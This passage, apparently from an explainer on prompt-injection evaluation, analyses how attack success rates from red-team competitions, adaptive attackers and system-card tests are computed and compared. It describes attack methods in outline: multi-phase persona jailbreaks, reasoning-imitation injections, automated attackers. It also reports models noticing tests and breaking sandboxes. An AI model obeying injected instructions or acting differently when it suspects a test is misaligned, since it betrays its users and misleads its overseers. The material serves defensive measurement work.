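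The benchmark's success rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in it has already worked at least once. Against Qwen3 VL, 53% of the selected attacks succeeded. Selecting attacks after a single success makes them look more reliable than they are, because some succeeded partly by luck. Many failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

Models that took part can be at a large disadvantage, especially the robust ones. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. Attacks originally found on Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model, so the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 caused at least 22 of its failures, about a third of the total. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would have been 1.7% or lower. Removing the attacks found on a vulnerable model changes its score relatively little, because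 it also fails against many attacks found on other models.

Anthropic dealt with this problem in two stages. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it warned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable with the others because that model had been included in the competition. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it left out all models that had been included. This is fairer, but the remaining scores measure only how well old attacks transfer to models that the participants never attacked.

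Leaving out the participating models doesn't remove all the bias, either. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so a new model may look less robust because its predecessor took part, or more robust if its developer trained it on the attacks the organisers passed on.

### The same model on two versions

The benchmark made from the 2026 competitions is usually called the IPI benchmark, for indirect prompt injection. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Fable 5's score on the smallest version comes from The Decoder's caption to Anthropic's chart. All the other scores come from the two Anthropic system cards and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

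| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July 2026) | 1,804 attacks (Anthropic, September 2026) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
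| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | – |

The launch system cards for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra report scores of 2.0% and 8.5%, but OpenAI tested Astra on a later and larger version of the benchmark, so the two scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that appears in both cards, scored 20.0% on the smaller version and 27.0% on the larger one. Opus 5 also did worse on a larger version, scoring 4.8%. Measured against that score, Astra is about 1.8 times as vulnerable as Opus 5, less than half the ratio that the launch scores imply.

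No fixed factor converts scores from one version to another, because Sol's score rose by a third while the scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled. A likely reason is that the scenarios changed as well as the attacks. The 1,130-attack version covers 28 scenarios, and Anthropic added nine more scenarios for the 1,804-attack version. If Opus 5's results on the original 28 stayed the same, it would have to fail 13.5% of the time on the nine new ones to average 4.8%. The same calculation for Sol gives 49%, assuming OpenAI's version has the same 37 scenarios.

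Attack success rates often differ this widely between scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition between attacking and defending programs, all running on one small open model. In a baseline test that used the same attacker and defender throughout, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine. An organiser could therefore change the average considerably by adding or removing a few scenarios, even with the same model and attacker.

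The set-up also changed between versions. In July, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards. In September, it left on Anthropic's standard classifiers for dangerous requests, which sometimes route a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 had the higher score in July, this may have contributed to the rise in Opus 5's score. The Astra result comes from a version of the model with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic's models ran without their specific protections against injection, so even the comparison between 4.8% and 8.5% is approximate.

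Fable 5.1 has the lowest score in the table, at 1.0% within 15 attempts and 0.1% on a single attempt. These figures rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Four were among the 5,471 runs that went to Fable 5.1 itself, and one was among the 1,653 that went to an older model. Five successes are enough to show that Fable 5.1 did far better on this benchmark than Sol or Gemini 3.7 Flash, but too few to rank it reliably against another model with a score of, say, 1.5%.

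A different attacker can reverse the ranking. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, indirect attacks by its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. On the IPI benchmark, Sol was the most robust and Luna the least. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, and weaker models may simply fail to carry out some of the attacker's goals.

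### Prizes, skill and time

Both competitions offered about $86 in prizes per participant. An attacker who could steal from thousands of inboxes with a single payload would have much more to gain, and so more reason to keep trying once the easy ideas had failed. Prize rules also affect where participants spend their time. In 2025, organisers rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a target, among other things. Rewarding quantity encourages participants to reuse a method that works instead of spending a week on the most robust model.

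The 2026 organisers tried to spread attackers' effort across the models by hiding the models' names and making the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and its number of attackers. The number of attempts still varied, with about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5.

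The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. Four of the five most widely applicable attack templates each came from a single person, so several models' results might have looked noticeably better if one of those people had not taken part. The choice of technique seems to have mattered less than the choice of model. When the researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, the most successful one, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, and most of the others worked between 3% and 4% of the time. The difference between the most and least robust models was much larger.

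OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, gives some idea of how much the participants missed. OpenAI ran it on a copy of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. But the set of 2,679 attacks includes 109 that succeeded against GPT-5.1, with no more than nine per scenario, so participants must have broken the model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The 13% therefore can't be the share of scenarios that anyone in the competition broke. The true gap may be smaller than 71 percentage points, but GPT-Red's result still shows that a model can do well in a public competition and be vulnerable in most of the same scenarios.

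The time limit affects some results more than others. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so an extra week might not have changed the success rates much. The number of scenarios broken at least once can only grow with time, so Opus 4.5's 13 out of 37 would probably have increased. Models that join late are also at a disadvantage because participants have already practised on the others. Zou and colleagues gave this as a possible reason for the high success rate against OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

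### CAISI's reading of the data

CAISI, which helped analyse the 2026 competition, highlighted the sharp differences between models. According to NIST, CAISI thinks these differences can help users judge the risk of models they might adopt, especially since more capable models weren't consistently safer. The data supports this when the gap between models is large. For example, Opus 4.5 was far more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in the competition and when the researchers replayed the selected attacks.

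Smaller gaps are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the replay, where Gemini failed against 45% of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

CAISI also sees competitions as most useful for models that already resist known attacks. That is a good reason to keep running them, and Gray Swan plans to hold one every quarter. But each new competition changes the benchmark. To tell whether models are improving or just facing different attacks, testers would need to run old and new models on the same version of the benchmark, with the same safeguards, and report the results for each scenario.

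## The metrics and what they can show

In one test on the IPI benchmark, a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0%. Developers and researchers call both of these an attack success rate (ASR), and use the term for other quantities too. The choice of metric can change a result by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes changes which product looks safer.

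### Several rates from one set of attempts

Suppose a tester makes n attempts on each of m scenarios, and c_i is the number that succeed on scenario i. The tester can then calculate:

- Per-attempt ASR = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m) / (m × n)
- Per-scenario ASR = (number of scenarios with at least one success) / m
- ASR at k = average over scenarios of [1 − C(n − c_i, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c_i, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. The formula reduces to the per-attempt ASR when k = 1 and to the per-scenario ASR when k = n. A per-scenario ASR therefore means little unless the tester also states n.

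The estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which counted a program as a success if it passed its tests. The paper found that calculating 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed rate p = c/n consistently gives too low a figure. If 1 of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeded, this formula gives a 50% chance of a success within ten attempts, while the estimator gives 67%. The gap narrows with more data, and for 4 successes in 200 attempts the two figures are 18.3% and 18.7%.

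*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator needs independent attempts from the same distribution and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. An adaptive attacker doesn't meet the first condition, because its 150th payload builds on the results of the previous 149. Ten attempts picked at random from a run of 200 would include some that the attacker could only have written late in the search. To learn what such an attacker can do in ten attempts, a tester has to look at the first ten of a run, preferably over several restarts.

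OpenAI reports some of its results the other way round, as a defender success rate:

Defender success rate = 1 − per-attempt ASR

OpenAI reports that this rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra against indirect injections by its automated attacker. This increase of less than four percentage points means that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was.

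For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, "worst-case" defender success over a budget of n attempts. The model gets credit for a test case only if it withstands all n attempts:

Worst-case success over n attempts = 1 − per-scenario ASR with n attempts

"Worst case" here means the worst result among the tester's attempts. The worst-case statement discussed earlier is a far stronger claim because it covers every payload an attacker could write.

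A comparison that mixes these rates can be worthless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They cite a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the study generated 392 responses to each harmful request and effectively counted a success if any of them succeeded. For the older method, it judged a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

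They also sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, without using any jailbreak method. They sent each request unchanged 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which used a slightly different judge, had reported 88% for the best method on this model. Much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

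### Why ten attempts are not ten times one

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Gray Swan tested it on the ART benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.953^k. The table compares the measurements with this formula and with a simple alternative in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

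| Attempts | Equal chance everywhere | Two kinds of scenario | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63% |

Assuming that an attempt has the same chance of success in every scenario gives a fair estimate for ten attempts but a very poor one for 100, because successes cluster in the easier scenarios. Further successes in a scenario that has already been broken don't add to the count, and the scenarios that remain are mostly the difficult ones. If attempts on the same scenario are independent, any difference in difficulty between scenarios pushes the measured curve below the formula's curve.

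The alternative fits closely, but many models can fit three measurements, so the fit doesn't prove that scenarios come in two kinds. Attempts on the same scenario may also fail together because their payloads are similar. The curve can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the single-attempt rate alone isn't enough to calculate the risk from 100 attempts.

Clustering can be much stronger than this. Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking. Anthropic reports a per-attempt ASR of 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all of them in one scenario. The 0.54% is therefore an average of a success rate of about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

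Extrapolating beyond the number of attempts in a test requires some assumption about the scenarios that haven't broken. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each test case has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It leads to a simple rule for predicting the rate after N attempts from the rate after a smaller number n:

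ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n / N)^α

A small α means many cases are very hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. In tests with jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

Opus 4.5's results after 10 and 100 attempts imply an α of about 0.25, and the rule then predicts roughly 79% after 1,000 attempts. The model with two kinds of scenario predicts 63%, because in that model the remaining scenarios never break. Both are consistent with the three measurements, so this test can't show whether the unbroken third of the scenarios was secure or would have broken with more attempts.

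Clustering also means that one product can be safer against a few attempts and another against many. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy example about programming problems that applies equally well to attacks. Suppose product A has three scenarios that break with probability 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, while product B has three that break with probability 5%, 10% and 25%. After one attempt at each scenario, the attacker has broken 53% of A's scenarios on average and 13% of B's, so A looks four times as vulnerable. After ten attempts, the average is about 67% for both. After 100, it is 70% for A and nearly 100% for B.

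This happens with real attacks too. Feng and colleagues found that a crude method, which makes small random changes to a prompt, was less successful against GPT-4.1-mini than another method on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% over most settings, while the rate of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts rose. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance of success, which 49 attempts were enough to exploit.

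### Counting the attempts until something breaks

A per-scenario ASR counts a scenario as broken whether the attacker needed two attempts or 199. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a scenario breaks. Its framework, STING, tests misuse, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get an agent to help with something illegal. The same way of measuring applies to injection, although the paper's results don't.

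For each harmful request, one model writes a strategy, consisting of an innocent-looking persona and a plan that splits the request into phases. Another model then works through the plan with the target agent for up to ten turns, and adjusts its messages when the agent refuses. If the strategy fails, STING tries a new one, up to a limit of ten, and it stops at the first strategy that completes every phase. S is the number of that strategy. The "discovery function" is the probability that the agent has broken by strategy s:

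Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

This is the same kind of curve as ASR at k, but it keeps the attempts in order, so it doesn't require them to be interchangeable. To reduce the curve to one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values and call the sum the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Suppose half of the requests succeed within ten strategies against each of two agents. Against the first agent, those requests all succeed with the first strategy, so its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Against the second, they succeed only with the tenth, so its RMJD is 0.5. Both agents have a 50% attack success rate after ten strategies, although each successful request takes ten times as many strategies against the second agent. Requests that still fail after ten strategies count as "not yet broken", which is a more careful description than "safe".

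Testers who stop at the first success save compute, but they can't calculate the per-attempt ASR because they don't learn how often later strategies would have worked. RMJD also depends on the maximum number of attempts and on what counts as an attempt, so an RMJD over ten strategies of up to ten turns each can't be compared with one over 200 single payloads.

A related quantity, the hazard, is the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. It makes the clustering in Opus 4.5's results easy to see. On ART, the hazard was 4.7% on the first attempt, averaged about 3.9% per attempt from the second to the tenth, and averaged about 0.65% from the 11th to the 100th. This is useful to a defender who can detect and block persistent attackers, because most of the easy successes come early and blocking someone after 50 failures would be too late to prevent them.

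### Probes that seem to help and hurt

Anthropic's coding tests in July 2026 gave Shade 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests with and without its probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the per-attempt ASR fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with the probes, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Whether the probes appear to help therefore depends on the metric.

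The counts are small. In 8,000 attempts, 0.45% is 36 successes and 0.41% is 33. A difference of three could easily arise by chance even if all the attempts were independent, and clustering makes it even less informative.

The change from 8 scenarios to 11 could also easily be due to chance. If each attempt at a scenario has a 0.25% chance of succeeding, a run of 200 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success, so the scenario can count as broken in one run and unbroken in the next. If ten of the 40 scenarios were like this, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 scenarios, so a gap of three would not be unusual.

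The most reasonable conclusion is that the test found no effect of the probes on Mythos 5 in coding. A probe that only flags or blocks suspicious content has no obvious way to make a scenario easier to break, so chance is a better explanation than harm for the three extra broken scenarios. For Opus 5 with extended thinking, the same probes cut the per-attempt ASR from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. An actual improvement is far more likely here because both metrics fell by about two-thirds.

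Anthropic's computer-use tests of November 2025 are an earlier example of such disagreement. With safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5's per-attempt ASR fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, but its per-scenario ASR rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. There were only 14 scenarios, so the rise means that attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios instead of 12.

The two metrics can also diverge for reasons other than noise. A safeguard might block most copies of a common attack but leave each scenario open to some rarer one. The per-attempt ASR would then fall, and users would be safer from attackers who send one payload each to many people. They would gain much less against an attacker who can keep trying the same target. Reporting both rates, along with the number of successes in each scenario, would let readers judge which case applies to them.

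### How much 2,800 attempts are worth

A large number of attempts can make a result look more precise than it is. With extended thinking and no probes, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 200 of 2,800 computer-use attempts (7.14%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus one percentage point. But the 200 successes came from only 7 of the 14 scenarios, which suggests that the attempts were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

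Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, which also arises when interviewers question many people in the same few villages:

Effective number of attempts = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of attempts, n is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than any other results) to 1 (identical). If the seven broken scenarios were all equally vulnerable, ρ would be about 0.08, and the 2,800 attempts would carry as much information as roughly 170 independent ones. The interval would then extend almost four percentage points either side of 7.14%. If a few of the seven scenarios produced most of the successes, the interval would be wider.

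The probes lowered Opus 4.8's per-attempt ASR to 5.11%, which would be a clear improvement if the attempts were independent, but is only suggestive after the correction. The number of broken scenarios went up here too, from 7 to 8. Since both runs used the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario could measure the difference more precisely, but that requires counts that the published table doesn't include.

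Running more attempts per scenario measures each scenario's own success rate more accurately and reveals rarer successes, but the tester still has only 14 scenarios from which to generalise. Opus 5 failed in one of the 14 (7.1%), with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 34%. That result is consistent with a product that fails in almost no such scenarios and with one that fails in a third of them. Mythos 5 failed in 4 of the 14, with an interval from 8% to 58%. Opus 5 may well be more robust than Mythos 5, but this test alone can't establish that.

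Without extended thinking, Opus 5's per-attempt ASR rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on. Anthropic similarly notes in the system card that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts and can't be told apart from noise. The table has no confidence intervals, though, and according to its notes, the bold type marking the best scores ignores the margin of error.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it doesn't cover a judge that makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and a judge model is 80% accurate on both. The judge tends to miss successes on one system and report false ones on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. With enough attempts, a tester could make both intervals very narrow and wrongly conclude with high confidence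 that the second system is less safe.

### What zero successes mean

When no attack succeeds, the natural estimate of the success rate is zero, and it comes with an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

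In the browser test described earlier, Anthropic gave attackers 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and no attempt succeeded against Opus 5 with both safeguards on. If each scenario counts as one trial, n is 129 and the bound is 2.3%, so the same attacker might still break up to that share of scenarios within 10 attempts. If each attempt counts as one trial, n is 1,290 and the bound is 0.23%.

The lower figure depends on all 1,290 attempts being independent, which is unlikely because successes cluster strongly in other tests. Ten failures in one scenario may show only that the scenario is hard. The 2.3% bound is safer because it needs only the scenarios to be independent.

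Anthropic ran the same 129 scenarios on Opus 5 with and without extended thinking, and no attack succeeded in either run. The second run adds no new scenarios, so the sample size is still 129. The result also doesn't distinguish Opus 5 from the other models in the test. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no successful attacks with the safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 had one. One success in 129 scenarios has an upper bound of about 3.6%, close to the 2.3% bound for zero successes. Without the safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, so its zero is due almost entirely to the safeguards.

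Both bounds also assume that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the claim covers. Anthropic describes the scenarios as curated environments, chosen so that the agent always sees the attack, with payloads from professional red-teamers, so they aren't a random sample of web browsing. The test is harder than ordinary use in some ways, but no formula can convert a rate for curated scenarios into a rate for the web.

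The bounds also apply only to this attacker with ten attempts, not to a better attacker or the same one with 200 attempts. The earlier comparisons of attackers suggest that this uncertainty is much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

A smaller test supports an even weaker conclusion. In November 2025, Shade broke none of 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and Anthropic wrote that the model "fully saturated this benchmark". With 0 successes in 14 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 19%. Anthropic sensibly planned stronger attackers, but more scenarios would also have helped. A tester would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack to support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of scenarios break.

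### What an average leaves out

All these rates count every successful attack equally, whether the agent archives the wrong newsletter or empties a bank account. If attacks on one product succeed 2% of the time and each success costs the user $5 to put right, the average loss per attempt is 10 cents. If attacks on another product succeed 0.2% of the time and each success costs $5,000, the average loss is $10, even though the ASR is a tenth as high.

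Researchers have suggested adding severity to the score. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes a proposal to rate how serious a violation is and how natural the attack looks, as well as whether it worked. Talokar and colleagues give each run a harm score from 0 to 100, based on how many of the intended steps the agent carried out correctly with its tools. This score usually agrees with the success rate, but when the attacker's request named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's harm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7 while its success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%.

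One reason, according to Talokar and colleagues, is that some agents answered from their own knowledge without calling any tools. The judge could accept these answers as completing a phase, but such answers earned few points for harm. The margins of error are 7 to 10 points, so chance could also explain part of the apparent disagreement for GPT-5.1.

Reporting a separate rate for each type of harm avoids having to decide how much weight each should get. OpenAI does this in a test of agents in simulated workplaces, where the danger comes from ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions instead of an attacker. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Luna caused an unwanted outcome in 19.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. But Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 33.5% for Luna, so a company worried mainly about payments might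 prefer Luna.

The breakdown can also show that an improvement is uneven. Adding the confirmation policy lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rate for unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate for data theft was effectively unchanged (4.3% to 4.5%). Each category contains fewer cases than the full set, and OpenAI gives no margins of error for the category rates.

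### From a success rate to the chance of a breach

A reader who sees an ASR of 1% may take it to mean a 1% chance of being hacked. In the terms used by Chouldechova and colleagues, the ASR estimates a probability that belongs to a particular threat model, which consists of a definition of success, a distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions under which they work. The tester chose all of these. The probability that a given user suffers a breach this year depends on what attackers and users actually do, and a rough estimate needs more terms:

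Expected breaches per year = F × E × A

Expected loss per year = F × E × A × L

F is the frequency of attacks, the number of hostile emails, pages or files that attackers aim at the users in a year. E is exposure, the share of these that the agent reads while it has the access needed to do harm. A is the probability that an attack works once the agent has read it, given the skill of real attackers. L is the average loss from a successful attack. An ASR is evidence only about A, and it is good evidence only if the test's attackers resemble real ones.

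Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each receive two hostile emails a year, and the agent reads half of them. (These numbers are invented.) With an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2%, the company can expect 10,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 20 breaches a year. The average employee then has only a 0.2% chance of being affected that year, but the security team should expect an incident every two or three weeks.

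A few skilled attackers can cause most of the breaches, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose 95% of hostile emails contain copied payloads that work 0.1% of the time, and 5% come from skilled attackers whose payloads work 20% of the time. The average success rate, A, is then about 1.1%, and the skilled attackers cause over 90% of the breaches. A benchmark of old payloads would measure the 0.1%, and an adaptive test might measure something like the 20%. The company needs the 1.1% figure, but can't calculate it from those two results without knowing the mix of attackers.

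Adaptive tests can also overstate A, because their attackers have the advantages described earlier over outsiders. F isn't constant, either. Criminals send more of the attacks that make them money, so a product that becomes popular or gains access to bank accounts may attract more attacks even if its ASR stays the same.

Clustering also affects how much the number of breaches varies from year to year. If the company's 20,000 hostile emails are all different and succeed independently, it will almost certainly have some breaches each year, usually close to 20. Now suppose the emails come from ten campaigns, each sending one payload to 2,000 people. Each payload has a 0.2% chance of being one that always works when the agent reads it, and otherwise it never works. The expected number of breaches is still 20 a year, but 98 years out of 100 have none, and in the other two the attacker gets into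 about 1,000 accounts at once.

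## What developers report about their own products

A company estimating its breaches this way would usually have to take the success rate from the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ widely in how much they disclose. They disclose it mostly in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

Reported results for recent Claude releases are mostly encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions and that, of the models compared, it refused malicious requests from users least often. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding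 and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a graphical screen.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. An injection test could therefore understate how often attacks succeed.

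"Similar or better" is a very brief summary of the results. Anthropic's cards from July and September 2026 give injection rates for each surface, with and without safeguards, and the rates vary greatly. VentureBeat compared the developers' disclosures around the release of Opus 4.8 and found that Google and Meta gave no injection rate in their cards. The table lists the main published tests.

| Developer and surface | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Metric | Result |
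|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Off / probes on | Per-attempt ASR | Fable 5.1: 56.87% / 12.80% |
| Anthropic, computer use | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Off / probes on | Per-attempt ASR | Fable 5.1: 0.07% / 0.07% |
| Anthropic, browser | Attacks first found on Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Off / auto mode on | Per-attempt ASR | Fable 5.1: 2.64% / 0% |
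| OpenAI, surfaces not separated | GPT-Red | Not stated | Not stated | Defender success rate | GPT-6 Astra: 99.79% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, IPI benchmark | Old competition attacks | 15 per scenario | Differ by developer | ASR at 15 | Fable 5.1: 1.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Google, tool use (research paper) | Teams of agents | 320 in each of 100 scenarios | Off | Per-scenario ASR | Gemini 4 Argon: 34% |
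| Google, Gemini 3 launch documents | – | – | – | – | No rate |
| Meta, model card | – | – | – | – | No rate |

The IPI row is the only one where two developers' models faced roughly the same attacks, though the benchmark versions differ slightly. The percentages in the other rows come from separate tests, so they can't be compared directly.

### One model on several surfaces

The July card for Opus 5 is the clearest evidence that a single number can't describe robustness. These are Anthropic's per-attempt success rates without safeguards and with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

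| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. Shade attacked the coding agents, while professional red-teamers supplied the browser payloads. A difference in attacker strength could therefore produce this gap even if the two surfaces were equally vulnerable.

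Comparing models within each column avoids that problem, but their ranking still differs between columns. Sonnet 5 was the most robust in coding and in the browser but only third in computer use. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally vulnerable in the browser, but in coding, attacks succeeded about 16 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it summarized the model's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The July figures support that description for browser agents but contradict it for coding agents.

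### The effect of thinking

Reasoning before acting sometimes helps a model notice more attacks. The first three rows below come from the July card, and the others come from the September card for Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic corrected an error in its earlier results. All are per-attempt rates without injection safeguards.

| Model and test | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
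| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger Shade | 19.47% | 40.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking more than halved the attack success rate in coding and nearly doubled it in the browser. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. With thinking on, attackers broke 23 of the 40 coding scenarios, down from 38, and 81 of the 129 browser scenarios, up from 60. The computer-use difference is small enough to be noise.

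Anthropic offers no explanation for the reversal. Thinking gives a model room to consider who wrote an instruction, but it may also lead the model to accept a plausible reason for obeying. Alternatively, payloads may work best in the setting where the attacker developed them. A tester could check this by developing separate attacks for each setting and trying each set in both.

Anthropic corrected an error in the test settings after Gray Swan discovered that its own runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because the default had changed. In July, the computer-use rate for Opus 5 "without thinking" was 0.39%, which made thinking look irrelevant. In the corrected run it was 3.57%, about nine times as high. The earlier comparison of 0.39% with 0.43% is still a good example of noise, but both of those runs used thinking. The error affected a published safety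 result for weeks, and nobody could have spotted it from the table.

Customers can no longer turn thinking off on some newer models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Developers can still adjust how much effort Opus 5.5 applies to a task, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains. Anthropic ran its September browser test at high effort, so the test didn't cover the configuration used by a company that chooses low effort to save money.

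### A stronger version of the same attacker

In September, Anthropic published two sets of coding results. Both used the same 40 scenarios and limit of 200 attempts, but the second used a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the per-attempt rates with thinking on.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
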